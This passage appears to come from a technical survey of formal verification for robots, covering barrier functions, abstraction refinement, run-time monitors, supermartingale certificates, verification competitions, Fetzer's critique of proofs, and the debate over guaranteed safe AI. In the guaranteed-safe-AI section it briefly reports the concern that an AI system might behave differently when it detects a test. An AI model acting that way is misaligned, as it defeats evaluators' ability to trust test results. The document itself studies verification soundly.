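If a robot can simulate a policy quickly, it can compute a barrier function without a grid or a neural network. *Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 2024 theorem that the value function of any policy is a control barrier function. The value is the robot's smallest future distance from the unsafe set under that policy. It can't decrease while the robot follows the policy, because it is a minimum over fewer and fewer remaining moments. The policy's own action therefore always meets the barrier condition.

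The policy that defines the barrier can differ from the one the filter protects. Simulating full braking for the cart gives $d - v^2/4$, while simulating the original policy gives $D$, which certifies fewer states. Either function can filter the actions of a third policy, such as a new neural network.

The theorem still holds for a finite simulation if the cart always comes closest to the wall before the simulation ends. Full braking stops the cart within 1.1 seconds from any speed up to 2.2 m/s, so a slightly longer simulation is enough. Under the original policy, however, a slow cart may coast for any length of time. A one-second simulation of that policy from 3 m and 2.2 m/s ends 0.88 m from the wall and looks safe, but the cart crashes 0.93 seconds later. Knoedler and colleagues saw the same effect on a simulated Segway, where a 5-second horizon led to failures and a 10-second one was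 long enough.

Time steps cause a subtler error. If the simulation records distance only at fixed steps, the computed time of closest approach is always a whole number of steps. The gradient, which the filter relies on, then jumps as the speed varies. Fitting a smooth curve through the recorded distances removes most of the error.

To handle disturbances, the method simulates many random sequences of them and keeps the worst result, so it gives no guarantee against a worse sequence it did not sample. The filter ran 100 times a second on a laptop with 64 sequences of five seconds each. It kept a small quadcopter clear of an obstacle on all six test routes, while the version without sampled disturbances collided on every route at the same setting. On a simulated one-fifth-scale racing car, the crash rate was 80% with no filter, 15% with a hand-made barrier function, 12% with the basic method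 and 9% with sampled disturbances.

### Refining a finite model with spurious counterexamples

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which Edmund Clarke and colleagues introduced in 2000, uses a model checker's false counterexamples to refine the model it checks. The checker searches a coarse finite model for a path to failure, and a second tool replays that path on the original system. If a real trajectory follows the path to the end, the counterexample is genuine. Otherwise, the tool finds the last cell on the path that real trajectories reach, and splits it to separate the states the system can reach along the path from those that could continue to the next cell.

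Three rounds of refinement are enough to remove the spurious crash from the 30-cell model of the braking cart:

| Round | Cell where the real cart drops out | Where the real cart is | States that could continue | Split at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25–1.50 m, 1.6–2.0 m/s | 1.50 m | 1.45 m or less | 1.45 m |
| 2 | 0.25–0.50 m, 0.4–0.8 m/s | 0.45–0.50 m | 0.40 m or less | 0.40 m |
| 3 | 0.50–0.75 m, 0.8–1.2 m/s | 0.70–0.75 m | 0.65 m or less | 0.65 m |

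The resulting 33 cells are enough to prove that the cart stays more than 0.20 m from the wall, which took 150 cells with the uniform grid. Refinement adds detail only where the proof needs it, but it may never finish because a continuous system always has more states to separate.

Counterexample-guided refinement uses reachability analysis to check the paths that model checking finds. A path is spurious only if no starting state in its first cell can follow it, and a single simulation tests only one starting state. Simulating a few starting states takes less computation than reachability analysis but may wrongly dismiss a genuine counterexample. That mistake doesn't make a later proof unsound, because splitting a cell never removes real behaviour from the model.

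### Learning the finite model from tests

Refinement needs a model that already covers everything the robot can do. If the robot exists only as a simulator that one can run, black-box checking learns a finite model from tests. Waga (2020), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking*, describes the loop:

1. Run tests and learn an automaton that reproduces their results.
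2. Model-check the automaton against the requirement.
3. If the checker finds a violation, run the same inputs on the simulator. If the simulator also violates the requirement, stop. Otherwise correct the automaton and return to step 2.
4. If the checker finds no violation, compare the automaton with the simulator on further tests. If they disagree, correct the automaton and return to step 2. If they never disagree, declare the requirement satisfied.

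A violation confirmed in step 3 is as reliable as any other falsification result. The verdict in step 4 is weaker, because the learned automaton may lack behaviour that the simulator has. It becomes a proof only under extra assumptions, such as a known limit on the number of states and enough tests to cover every automaton of that size.

Waga introduced the use of STL robustness in step 4. Suppose a legged robot withstands one or two gusts in a row but falls at the third, and the tests so far contained at most two. The learned automaton may then predict that the robot never falls. Random comparisons might take a long time to produce three gusts in a row. A robustness-guided search measures the margin before falling and tries a third gust because that margin shrinks from, say, 10° after one gust to 3° after two. The robot falls, and the corrected automaton keeps track of the number of gusts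 in a row.

The automaton doesn't depend on the requirement being tested, so testers can reuse it for other requirements, whereas ordinary falsification discards its results after each search. In Waga's experiments, the method with a genetic algorithm falsified more requirements on average than Breach, an established falsification tool, and scaled much better as the number of requirements grew. The method handles only safety requirements, and testers must first divide the continuous inputs and outputs into a small number of levels.

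### Turning a proof's assumptions into run-time checks

A proof about a model applies to a robot only while the robot behaves as the model allows. ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, generates a monitor that checks this condition. It takes the model used in a safety proof, a program containing differential equations, and derives a formula relating two successive measurements. The formula is true only if the model could have produced the second measurement from the first. A theorem prover carries out the derivation, so the monitor comes with its own proof of correctness.

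The barrier function $d - v^2/3$ proves that the cart is safe if its braking deceleration is always at least 1.5 m/s². With measurements every 0.25 s, a check on this assumption tests whether the speed drops by at least 0.375 m/s between measurements until the cart is about to stop. A similar inequality limits the distance travelled.

If worn brakes slow the cart at 1.4 m/s² instead of 1.6, it hits the wall from 2.08 m/s, although the proof predicts that it will stop in time. The conformal monitor, calibrated on unworn brakes, raises no alarm. The speed drops by only 0.35 m/s in the first quarter of a second of braking, so the new check fails when the cart is still 1.02 m from the wall. If wear has reduced full braking in the same proportion, to 1.75 m/s², switching to full braking at that moment stops the cart 17 cm from the wall.

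The two drops differ by only 0.025 m/s, so the speed sensor has to be that precise. Measuring over half a second doubles the difference, but then full braking leaves only 9 cm.

An engineer can protect a learned policy without proving anything about its network. The engineer proves that every action meeting some condition is safe, such as any braking rate above a minimum that depends on the state, and a safety filter enforces that condition at run time. The proof then holds whatever the network does. The filter's fallback still needs its own margin for faults such as worn brakes, because the proof that the fallback is safe relies on the same model as the first proof.

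## Whether scale trades against expressiveness

Manganaris and colleagues expect methods that accept richer specifications to scale worse, and their three categories follow that order. The best evidence comes from grids. The largest finite model of a robot described earlier had four state variables and needed 810,000 cells, and a Hamilton-Jacobi grid over six variables takes terabytes of memory. By contrast, barrier functions, which prove only safety, have done so for a network of more than 13,000 oscillators. Because of the lower bound on the size of an accurate abstraction, better software cannot remove the exponential growth in general.

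However, that growth comes from the number of state variables and depends little on the formula. Proving only that the cart never touches the wall takes as many grid cells as checking every omega-regular formula. A richer formula adds an automaton, and the model checker explores pairs of cells and automaton states. The automaton for visiting both offices repeatedly has three states, so it triples the model, whereas one more state variable, divided into 30 intervals, multiplies it by 30.

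Formulas can also require a lot of computation, because in the worst case an automaton is exponentially larger than its formula. But this growth comes from the formula's length, and a long safety formula can need a larger automaton than a short reactivity formula.

### Whether the categories are nested

The order would be easiest to defend if each category could prove every property that the more scalable categories can. This condition holds for safety, because every safety property is also an obligation property, the class assigned to reachability analysis. It fails for stability, which requires the system to eventually stay close to the goal forever. That requirement has the form $FG\,p$, a persistence property outside the obligation class.

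Every obligation property is also a recurrence property. If "the legged robot eventually stays upright" were a recurrence property, there would be a test on prefixes such that a run has infinitely many passing prefixes exactly when the robot eventually stays upright. A run in which the robot never falls satisfies the property, so some prefix of it passes. If the robot instead falls right after that prefix, gets up and stays up, the run still satisfies the property, so a longer prefix that includes the fall passes. Repeating this forever produces a run with infinitely many passing prefixes in which the robot keeps falling, so no such test exists and the property is not an obligation property.

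A Lyapunov function avoids the problem if trajectories can never leave its level sets, because "enter the set, and never leave it once inside" is an obligation property.

With random disturbances, there may be no such set. Suppose each step multiplies a docking robot's distance from the dock by 0.4 or 1.4, with equal probability. The distance shrinks by 10% on average and converges to zero with probability 1. However, each step also has a 50% chance of taking the robot 40% further away, so from any positive distance it can leave every region "within $c$ of the dock". The robot eventually stays within 1 cm with probability 1, but there is no invariant region around the dock that would turn this into an obligation property. The categories are therefore not nested, even when certificates are limited to safety and stability.

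### Certificates for every omega-regular requirement

*Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) introduced the first supermartingale certificate for the whole omega-regular class of specifications. A supermartingale is a random quantity that never rises on average.

Their rule uses Streett pairs. A trajectory satisfies the pair $(A, B)$ if it visits the set $A$ only finitely often or the set $B$ infinitely often. A deterministic automaton with a finite list of such pairs can express any omega-regular requirement. For each pair, the engineer needs a function $V \geq 0$ and constants $\varepsilon, M > 0$ such that the average value after one step satisfies

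$$\mathbb{E}[V(x')] \;\leq\; \begin{cases} V(x) - \varepsilon & \text{if } x \in A \setminus B, \\ V(x) + M & \text{if } x \in B, \\ V(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Without randomness, $V$ can never rise again once the trajectory stops visiting $B$. Each visit to $A$ then lowers $V$ by at least $\varepsilon$, and $V$ cannot fall below zero, so the trajectory can visit $A$ only finitely many times. With randomness, a convergence theorem by Robbins and Siegmund gives the same conclusion with probability 1.

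For the docking robot, $A$ contains all distances above 1 cm, $B$ is empty, and $V$ is the distance. The distance falls by more than 0.1 cm on average there, so the rule holds with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ cm. For a robot that must keep returning to office 1, $A$ contains every state, $B$ is the office, and $V$ can be the number of steps until the next visit. On a 20-step circuit, $V$ falls by one at each step until the robot reaches the office, then jumps from 0 to 19 when it leaves.

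In general, $V$ depends on the states of both the automaton and the robot, and the proof also needs an invariant that excludes unreachable states.

"Complete" has two meanings for these certificates. The algorithm by Abate and colleagues is complete relative to a template, meaning it can find a polynomial certificate of the chosen degree if one exists, though the general procedure is practical only for small problems. In the broader sense, completeness means that a certificate of some shape must exist. Abate's 2025 review lists theorems that establish this for some supermartingale certificates. They use Lévy's 0–1 law, by which the probability of an event, given the history so far, tends to 1 on runs where the event happens and to 0 on all others. He calls this a newer and less explored area.

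The original rule can only prove that a requirement holds with probability 1. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) extends it to requirements that hold with probability at least $p$. Its running example is a random walk that drifts left but stops for good if it ever crosses 100. The requirement is that the walk visits the negative numbers again and again. The original rule cannot certify this, because there is a small chance that the walk gets stuck first.

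The demonstrations use very small systems. Abate and colleagues solved 11 examples in under 30 seconds each, but the systems they describe have a single real-valued state variable, such as a room's temperature. Henzinger and colleagues tested their method on random walks.

Two of the room examples allow a fairly controlled test of the trade-off, because they use the same dynamics and require the same outputs: a controller, an invariant and a certificate. The tool took 4.1 seconds when the temperature had to eventually stay within 3 K of its target. It took 28.6 seconds, about seven times as long, for the richer requirement that the temperature stay below 310 K and that the room be hot infinitely often if it is cold infinitely often. This slowdown is consistent with the trade-off, but it comes from only one tool and one room.

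Some attempts to prove that a program stops fail because the tool searches too narrow a class of functions. Consider a program that subtracts 1, then 2, then 3 and so on from a number $x$ until $x$ drops below zero. The natural function to use in the proof is $x$ itself, since it falls in every round, but the usual rule forbids negative values and the last subtraction can make $x$ negative. The function $\max(x+1, 0)$ obeys the rule but isn't linear, so a tool that searches only linear functions won't find it.

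Takisaka, Qing and Zhang (2026), in *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification*, relax the rule and verify 20.0 to 23.5 percentage points more of 170 synthetic programs. The relaxed rule can be unsound when programs are random. In a known counterexample, the value falls by 1 on average in every round, but only because of increasingly large and increasingly rare drops, and the program runs forever with probability at least one half. Takisaka and colleagues prove that polynomial certificates remain sound under the relaxed rule for a broad class of random inputs, including all bounded ones.

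### Signal temporal logic by reachability

Reachability methods have also moved beyond reach-avoid requirements. Manganaris and colleagues cite work from 2020 that connects Hamilton-Jacobi analysis with STL. For a fixed policy without disturbances, one can work outward from the innermost operator. For example, the states that satisfy "nearly stopped at some time in the next three seconds" form the backward reachable tube of the nearly stopped states. That tube can then serve as the target or the safe set for the next operator. Each temporal operator adds one reachability problem on the same grid, so computation grows with the length of the formula, while the exponential growth still comes from the number of state variables.

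With forward sets, a set-propagation tool can confirm an "always" requirement by checking each set in turn. An "eventually" requirement is harder, because the simple check needs one moment when the entire set satisfies the condition, and there may be no such moment. Suppose the cart must be between 1.4 and 1.5 m from the wall at some time in the first three seconds. A cart that starts at 2 m/s passes through this strip after about 0.75 seconds, and one that starts at 1 m/s after 1.5 seconds. Every cart meets the requirement, but the check fails because the carts are never all in the strip at the same time. Splitting the starting speeds into narrow ranges fixes this but requires more runs. The method by Hashemi and colleagues avoids the problem by bounding the robustness of each whole trajectory.

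Like a goal with a deadline, a formula with only finite time bounds is both a safety and a guarantee property, however deeply its operators are nested. It is therefore at the bottom of Manna and Pnueli's hierarchy. Extending reachability analysis to bounded STL allows far more complicated requirements without moving up that hierarchy.

### Dimension, horizon and network size

"Scale" can mean the number of state variables, the length of the run, the size of the network, or the effort of finding a proof rather than checking one. The 2026 competition for neural-network controllers shows that these measures can disagree. Sasaki and colleagues ran four tools on the same hardware. CORA reached a proof or a confirmed violation in 21 of its 23 instances, CROWN-Reach in 21 of 22, and JuliaReach in 15 of 17. immrax entered only six instances and assumed that the network updates its action continuously,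 which changes some verdicts.

Each time in the table is the time to a proof unless the entry mentions a violation. A dash means the tool's results do not list the benchmark.

| Benchmark | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
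| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 20 | Unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | Unknown |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | 227 s, smaller starting set | Unknown | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Unknown | – | Unknown |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | Violation, 6.8 s | Violation, 6.1 s | Violation, 1.9 s |

The number of state variables is a poor guide to difficulty here. CORA verified the 12-variable quadrotor in half a minute. The four-variable cart-pole took seven times as long, even though CORA used only 40% of each variable's starting range, which is under 3% of the original volume. The cart-pole's network acts every 20 milliseconds for ten seconds, so CORA has to pass a set of states through it 500 times, and each pass adds some error.

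On every benchmark except docking, at least one tool reached a verdict on the full problem or, in CORA's case, on a reduced version that the competition table counts as solved. For docking, JuliaReach proved the requirement only for a smaller range of starting speeds. The requirement is a plain safety property: the spacecraft's speed must always stay below a limit that rises with its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear formula for this limit, since the dynamics and the controller are relatively simple. A specification can therefore be hard to verify because of the shape of its safe region, which the temporal hierarchy does not measure.

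Results depend on the tool as much as on the benchmark. On the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 parts and needed almost an hour, while JuliaReach succeeded only with starting ranges a hundred times narrower. JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14 in one year, after its developers rewrote some of its libraries, so a difference of that size between two published methods may reflect only their software.

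The quadrotor result also conflicts with the survey's ranking, by which certificates should scale better than reachability analysis. Li and colleagues could not verify a Lyapunov function for their 12-variable quadrotor, and their cart-pole certificate took 21 hours to verify. But CORA's proof covers five seconds of flight from one starting set, while a Lyapunov function covers all future time from an entire region. On these systems, the time and region a guarantee covers seem to matter more than the class of the formula.

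The survey's high rating for certificates makes more sense for finding a candidate than for checking it. Training a neural certificate on samples takes relatively little effort, and most of the work is in the final proof. For simple templates, the reverse can be true. In a variant of the room example, a separate rule kept the temperature below 310 K and the engineer supplied the invariant. The solver took 0.03 of the total 4.6 seconds to find the controller and certificate.

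All of these proofs are for networks much smaller than current robot policies. None of the competition's networks has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and none takes more than 12 inputs. The quadrotor's controller, with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, has about 9,300 weights. OpenVLA-7b, one of the policies in the failure searches described earlier, has about seven billion, or 750,000 times as many. It also takes camera images, and a single colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. Giving up expressiveness does not remove this difference in scale, because even the simplest safety proofs in the competition are for these small networks.

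### Rich formulas without a proof

Falsification avoids this limit, because a tool like the one by Peltomäki and Porres only needs to run the system.

The companion competition tests how much the formula matters. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight tools on STL requirements, with ten runs per requirement and usually up to 1,500 simulations per run, and declares no winner. The input signals either took a form chosen by each team or had a prescribed number of constant segments. The table gives results for one method, Part-X, which repeatedly divides the input space and had a budget of 2,000 simulations.

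| Requirement | Temporal structure | Chosen form: successful runs, mean simulations | Prescribed form: successful runs, mean simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap between the last two of five cars is at most 40 | Always | 10 of 10, 19 | 10 of 10, 18 |
| The gap keeps returning to at least 15 | Always eventually | 10 of 10, 24 | 10 of 10, 18 |
| The gap keeps returning to at least 8 and stays there for a while | Always eventually always | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
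| After shifting into first gear, a car stays in it for 2.5 s | Always, if–then, always | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, 13 |
| A condenser's pressure stays between 87 and 87.5 | Always | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

For the cars, the most deeply nested formula was the hardest to violate, as the trade-off predicts. But no tool reported a violation of the condenser requirement, which has a single "always", and the results don't show whether a violation exists. For the gear requirement, changing only the form of the inputs raised Part-X's successes from zero to ten out of ten. Other tools found violations of the third car requirement, so Part-X's failure there is better evidence about its search than about the formula.

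Falsification can handle rich formulas and large systems together because it does not prove that the formulas hold. Any general trade-off between scale and expressiveness must therefore also include the strength of the guarantee.

### Learning from finite experience

One theorem does connect expressiveness with a hard limit, but the limit is on learning. Yang and colleagues, cited by Manganaris and colleagues, proved that finite experience can guarantee a near-optimal policy only for the simplest LTL objectives.

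A legged robot that has two gaits and must never fall illustrates the difficulty. One gait never fails, and the other fails with a small probability $p$ at each step, but the learner doesn't know which is which. Suppose the learner can take $n$ steps before it must commit to a gait, and $p = 1/(1000n)$. The chance of seeing a fall during learning is then at most 0.1%. Without a fall, the learner can only guess, so for at least one of the two arrangements it will choose the wrong gait almost half the time or more. A robot that uses the wrong gait forever will eventually fall with probability 1. No fixed amount of training is enough, because for every $n$ there is a $p$ small enough to cause the same problem.

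The problem disappears when a requirement has a fixed deadline, because over $H$ steps the wrong gait fails with probability at most $Hp$, which is negligible when $n$ is large compared with $H$. Requirements without a deadline are the hard ones. These include "never fall" as well as the far richer reactivity properties, so the theorem does not support a gradual trade-off in which each richer class is harder to learn. The theorem also applies only when the environment is unknown. With a correct model of the robot, a barrier function can prove "never fall" for all time.

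The discounted semantics by Alur and colleagues gives later events less weight, which has much the same effect as a deadline. In the simplest version, a fall at step $k$ costs $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per step, the expected cost of the bad gait is

$$\frac{p\gamma}{1 - \gamma(1-p)} \approx 0.01.$$

The bad gait then scores 0.99 out of 1, and a learner can guarantee a nearly optimal score from finite data. But, as with the office robot's short circuit, a high score is not evidence that the policy satisfies the original formula.

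## What a proof about a model says about the robot

Suppose we have proved that the cart, starting at 2 m/s and braking at 1.6 m/s², stops 0.25 m from the wall. On wet ground the policy's braking falls to 1.3 m/s², so the cart needs 1.54 m to stop but has only 1.5 m, and it would hit the wall at about 0.3 m/s. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't apply on wet ground because the cart brakes less hard there than the model assumes.

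Every formal result about a robot is conditional in this way. It depends on the specification and on a model of the dynamics, the sensors and the surroundings. Suppose the sensor that measures $d$ sits 10 cm behind the front bumper. A cart that starts at 2.15 m/s on dry ground satisfies "always $d \geq 0$" with about 6 cm to spare, but its bumper hits the wall.

### Fetzer's objection and the replies

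Computer scientists fought over the same gap for ordinary software in the late 1980s. In 1969 Tony Hoare had called programming "an exact science", because one can in principle deduce every consequence of running a program from its text. The philosopher James Fetzer attacked this view in *Program Verification* (1988). He argued that we can prove theorems about algorithms because they are logical structures. But a program running on a computer is part of a physical system, and we can learn how a physical system behaves only from experience, which never gives certainty. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

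Ten verification researchers answered Fetzer in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), saying that nobody in the field claimed an absolute guarantee and that he had attacked a parody. Fetzer replied that Hoare and Dijkstra had claimed such a guarantee. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract objects, from relative verification, which applies to physical systems but is never conclusive.

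Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), reports two other replies. Bevier, Smith and Young argued that a physical logic gate behaves so much like its mathematical counterpart that the difference hardly matters, and that anyone who rejects the link between them must also reject physics. Dobson and Randell thought the verifiers had oversold their work and Fetzer had overlooked that a proof can be good evidence without being a guarantee.

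Barwise treats program verification as applied mathematics, with the same limits as any other branch. He thinks our models of computers are better than most, and that the hard part is modelling the users and surroundings. He notes that many bugs come from situations the designers failed to anticipate. A reader later pointed out that Barwise's quotation from Hoare had dropped the words "in any given environment", so Hoare's original claim was conditional.

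I think Fetzer was right about certainty, but it doesn't follow that proofs are of little use.

In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) says the objection works only against someone who wants to abandon testing. The developers of seL4, a fully verified operating system kernel, still test its timing, the assumptions behind the proof, and whether the verified interface is the one they intended. Paulson also mentions a study of C compilers that found bugs in the unverified parts of CompCert, a largely verified compiler.

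### From a program to a learned policy

*The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989) distinguishes "illocutionary" specifications, which relate a program's inputs to its outputs, from "perlocutionary" ones, which describe the program's effect on the world. For a program that controls landings at an airport, an illocutionary specification might require it to clear an aircraft only after the previous one has left the runway. One can prove this from the program's text. A perlocutionary specification requires the aircraft to land safely, which also depends on sensors, radios, obedient pilots and the absence of aircraft outside the system. Proving that requires a mathematical theory of all these things.

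For a learned policy, "command 1.6 m/s² of braking whenever the measured distance is 1.5 m or less" concerns only the network's input and output, so a network verifier can check it from the weights. Proving "never touch the wall" also requires models of the floor, the brakes and the sensor. The gap Fetzer described, between a program and the chip that runs it, is usually the smallest part of the problem for a robot. Cameras make the rest of the problem harder, because no formula gives the pixels that a given scene will produce.

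### What each method presupposes

The table applies each method to the wet floor. It assumes that water reduces full braking from 2 to about 1.63 m/s², in the same proportion as it reduces the policy's braking.

| Result | What it presupposes | The cart on the wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case proof | Model errors and disturbances stay within the stated bounds | The proof allows braking of 1.5 to 1.7 m/s², and the floor gives 1.3 |
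| Probabilistic proof | The noise has the stated distribution | The model has independent slips that average out, but water weakens every step |
| Falsification | The simulator reproduces the real failures | A dry-floor search finds no crash up to 2 m/s, but starts above 1.97 m/s now crash |
| Failure rate from trials | Test conditions match those in use | For starts spread evenly from 1 to 2 m/s, 299 clean dry runs support a rate below 1%, but the wet rate is 2.5% |
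| Conformal monitor | The sensors are right, and calibration runs resemble new ones | It forecasts a clearance of 0.25 m and raises no alarm |
| Switching safety filter | The fallback works as modelled | It takes over 7 cm from the wall, but full braking now needs 9 cm |

All six results assume a dry floor, so they can all look good and still fail when the floor is wet. Agreement between methods that use the same model is therefore weak evidence about the robot. A run-time check of the model's assumptions, like the one that detected the worn brakes, would also detect the wet floor.

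### Replacing a camera with a simpler model

One way to narrow the gap is to replace the part that nobody can model with a simpler description and measure how well the description fits. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) does this for a simulated car that uses a camera to stay in its lane. A neural network estimates the car's heading and its distance from the lane centre, and an ordinary program computes the steering.

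The method divides the car's possible states into regions. In each region, it captures any typical bias by fitting a linear function from the true values to the network's estimates. It then finds the largest deviation from that function at which the steering program still keeps the car within a chosen safe set. The program checker CBMC confirms that the actual steering code is safe if every estimate stays within these limits.

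The proof does not establish that the real network stays within these bounds, so Hsieh and colleagues test this by sampling. In some conditions over 90% of the network's estimates fell within the bounds, but in parts of the state space the match was much poorer, so the simpler model is not a true over-approximation. If the car processes 20 images a second, a 90% match leaves two estimates a second that the proof does not cover. The match rate is not a probability of safety, because a single bad estimate may do no harm, and Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading it as one. It is more useful for showing where the network is weak. The runway proof by Lin and colleagues has the same structure, with error bounds taken from test images.

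### Verifying unknown dynamics in a latent space

In *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) verify a system without using its equations. Their largest example is a simulated robot that steers around obstacles using 24 range readings. Its state has 26 dimensions, so a grid with 30 intervals per dimension would need more than $10^{38}$ cells.

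An encoder network compresses each state to a point in a two-dimensional "latent" space. Several real states can share one latent point and then move to different places, so the method has to predict a set of next points. It trains a Gaussian process with an extra, unobserved input, varies that input to generate the set, and widens the set by an error bound. It then builds a standard finite abstraction of the latent space, enlarging obstacles and shrinking the goal to allow for errors in mapping them. If every path from a cell reaches the goal safely, so does every real state that the encoder maps to that cell.

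The method verified about 48% of the latent space for this robot, and building the abstraction took 1.7 hours on average. That percentage may differ from the share of real states covered. On a six-dimensional example without an obstacle, the method verified the whole latent space. After 51 minutes, using a grid on the original six dimensions had verified only the states already in the goal.

Reed and colleagues report at least 99.99% confidence in the abstraction. This figure covers the random sampling used to map the regions into the latent space, but not the assumptions that the dynamics are smooth enough for the error bound, that the training data suffice, and that there is no noise. The example also suits the method because the obstacles are fixed, so the robot's position determines all 24 readings. If someone moves a chair, the readings and the dynamics change, and the proof no longer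 applies.

### Evidence from physical machines

Two of the safety filters described earlier have been tested on physical robots. The quadcopter using the filter of Knoedler and colleagues avoided its obstacle only when the filter accounted for sampled disturbances. The theorem behind the filter was the same in both cases, so the difference came from whether the model included the disturbances.

The wheeled robots using Kim and colleagues' learned filter still collided occasionally. The exact function that the filter approximates would have prevented these collisions in the model. The trials don't show whether the approximation or the mismatch between the model and the physical robots caused them, and a few minutes of driving is a small sample.

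Larger systems usually have proofs only for their software. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) describes the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to rule out internal bugs in the onboard software, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

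### The dispute over guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes much broader guarantees for advanced AI. The proposal combines a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof or a bound on the probability of harm. The world model must cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and should over-approximate these effects where feasible.

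They mainly argue that test results hold only while conditions stay the same. A self-driving car may complete a million safe miles before human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them. A system might also behave differently when it detects a test. They point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4%.

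Dickson thinks adequate world models are out of reach in the near term, because physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules and nobody can measure the starting conditions precisely enough. He uses self-driving cars as a test case because companies have invested heavily in them and lives are at stake, yet none comes with a proof that it won't crash. He says bridge models give estimates, and engineers treat them that way. The bridge example therefore supports the value of theory better than the need for formal proof.

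Dickson's post argues that proving DNA sequences harmless would require simulating whole human bodies for years. A commenter objects that the actual proposal was only to check narrower questions, such as whether a synthesiser can produce certain pathogens. The definition by Dalrymple and colleagues also allows probability bounds and several competing world models, so it doesn't require one exact simulation.

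In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that after proving a property of a world model, someone must still show that the model matches the world. He would rather spend the effort analysing specific threats directly.

Moving the problem can still be worthwhile if the new problem is easier. For the cart, a proof reduces a question about infinitely many trajectories to whether the brakes deliver at least 1.33 m/s², which an engineer can measure in an afternoon. For a household robot that must not harm anyone, the world model would have to cover what people do around the robot, and no comparable measurement exists to check that. The case for guarantees is therefore strongest when the specification involves only a few measurable quantities.

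The British research agency ARIA, where Dalrymple worked, funded a programme based on this approach. According to Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original aim, in its 2024 thesis, was to show that frontier AI could be useful in business and safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA says on its *Safeguarded AI* page that the programme now concentrates on tools and cybersecurity because of rapid progress in frontier AI. Software avoids much of the modelling problem, but the change is not evidence that physical guarantees are impossible.

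### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. Dalrymple and colleagues call for safety cases with quantified guarantees and accept both theoretical and empirical evidence.

Trials alone are rarely enough to show that a busy robot is reliable. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What "Safe Robot" Means*, note that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99% of them right makes 100 mistakes a day. Showing by trials, with 95% confidence, that a robot this busy makes fewer than one mistake a year would take about 11 million movements without a mistake, or three years of operation.

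A safety case for the cart could combine three kinds of evidence. Suppose engineers lower the maximum starting speed to 1.9 m/s after the wet-floor tests.

| Claim | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The cart stops at least 6 cm from the wall if it brakes at 1.3 m/s² or more and its distance reading is at most 5 cm too high | Proof | Whether both conditions hold |
| Both conditions hold at this site | Brake tests on wet and dry floors, and sensor checks | Ice, oil and later wear |
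| If braking is too weak, full braking starts in time | A run-time monitor, tested with weakened brakes | Faults that affect the brakes and the monitor together |

A fault tree can combine such claims into a crash probability. If braking is too weak in 1 run in 1,000 and the monitor fails in 1% of runs, multiplying the two gives about one crash in 100,000 runs. This assumes that the monitor is no more likely to fail when braking is weak. But on ice the wheels may lock, and a speed sensor on the wheels then reads zero, as if the cart had stopped. If the monitor therefore misses half of the weak-braking runs, the cart crashes about once in 2,000 runs.

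Zheng and colleagues propose writing the conditions as contracts between components. A perception component's contract might state what lighting and sensor quality the component needs and how accurate it should then be. When a condition isn't met, the component should output "unknown" so that the rest of the system can react. The open research problems they list include combining different kinds of evidence and keeping certification current over a system's life.

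Retraining the cart's policy shows why the second problem is hard. The brake tests on the floor remain useful because they concern the hardware, but the engineers must redo the proof about the network's braking commands and recalibrate any monitor that relies on forecasts of the old policy's behaviour.
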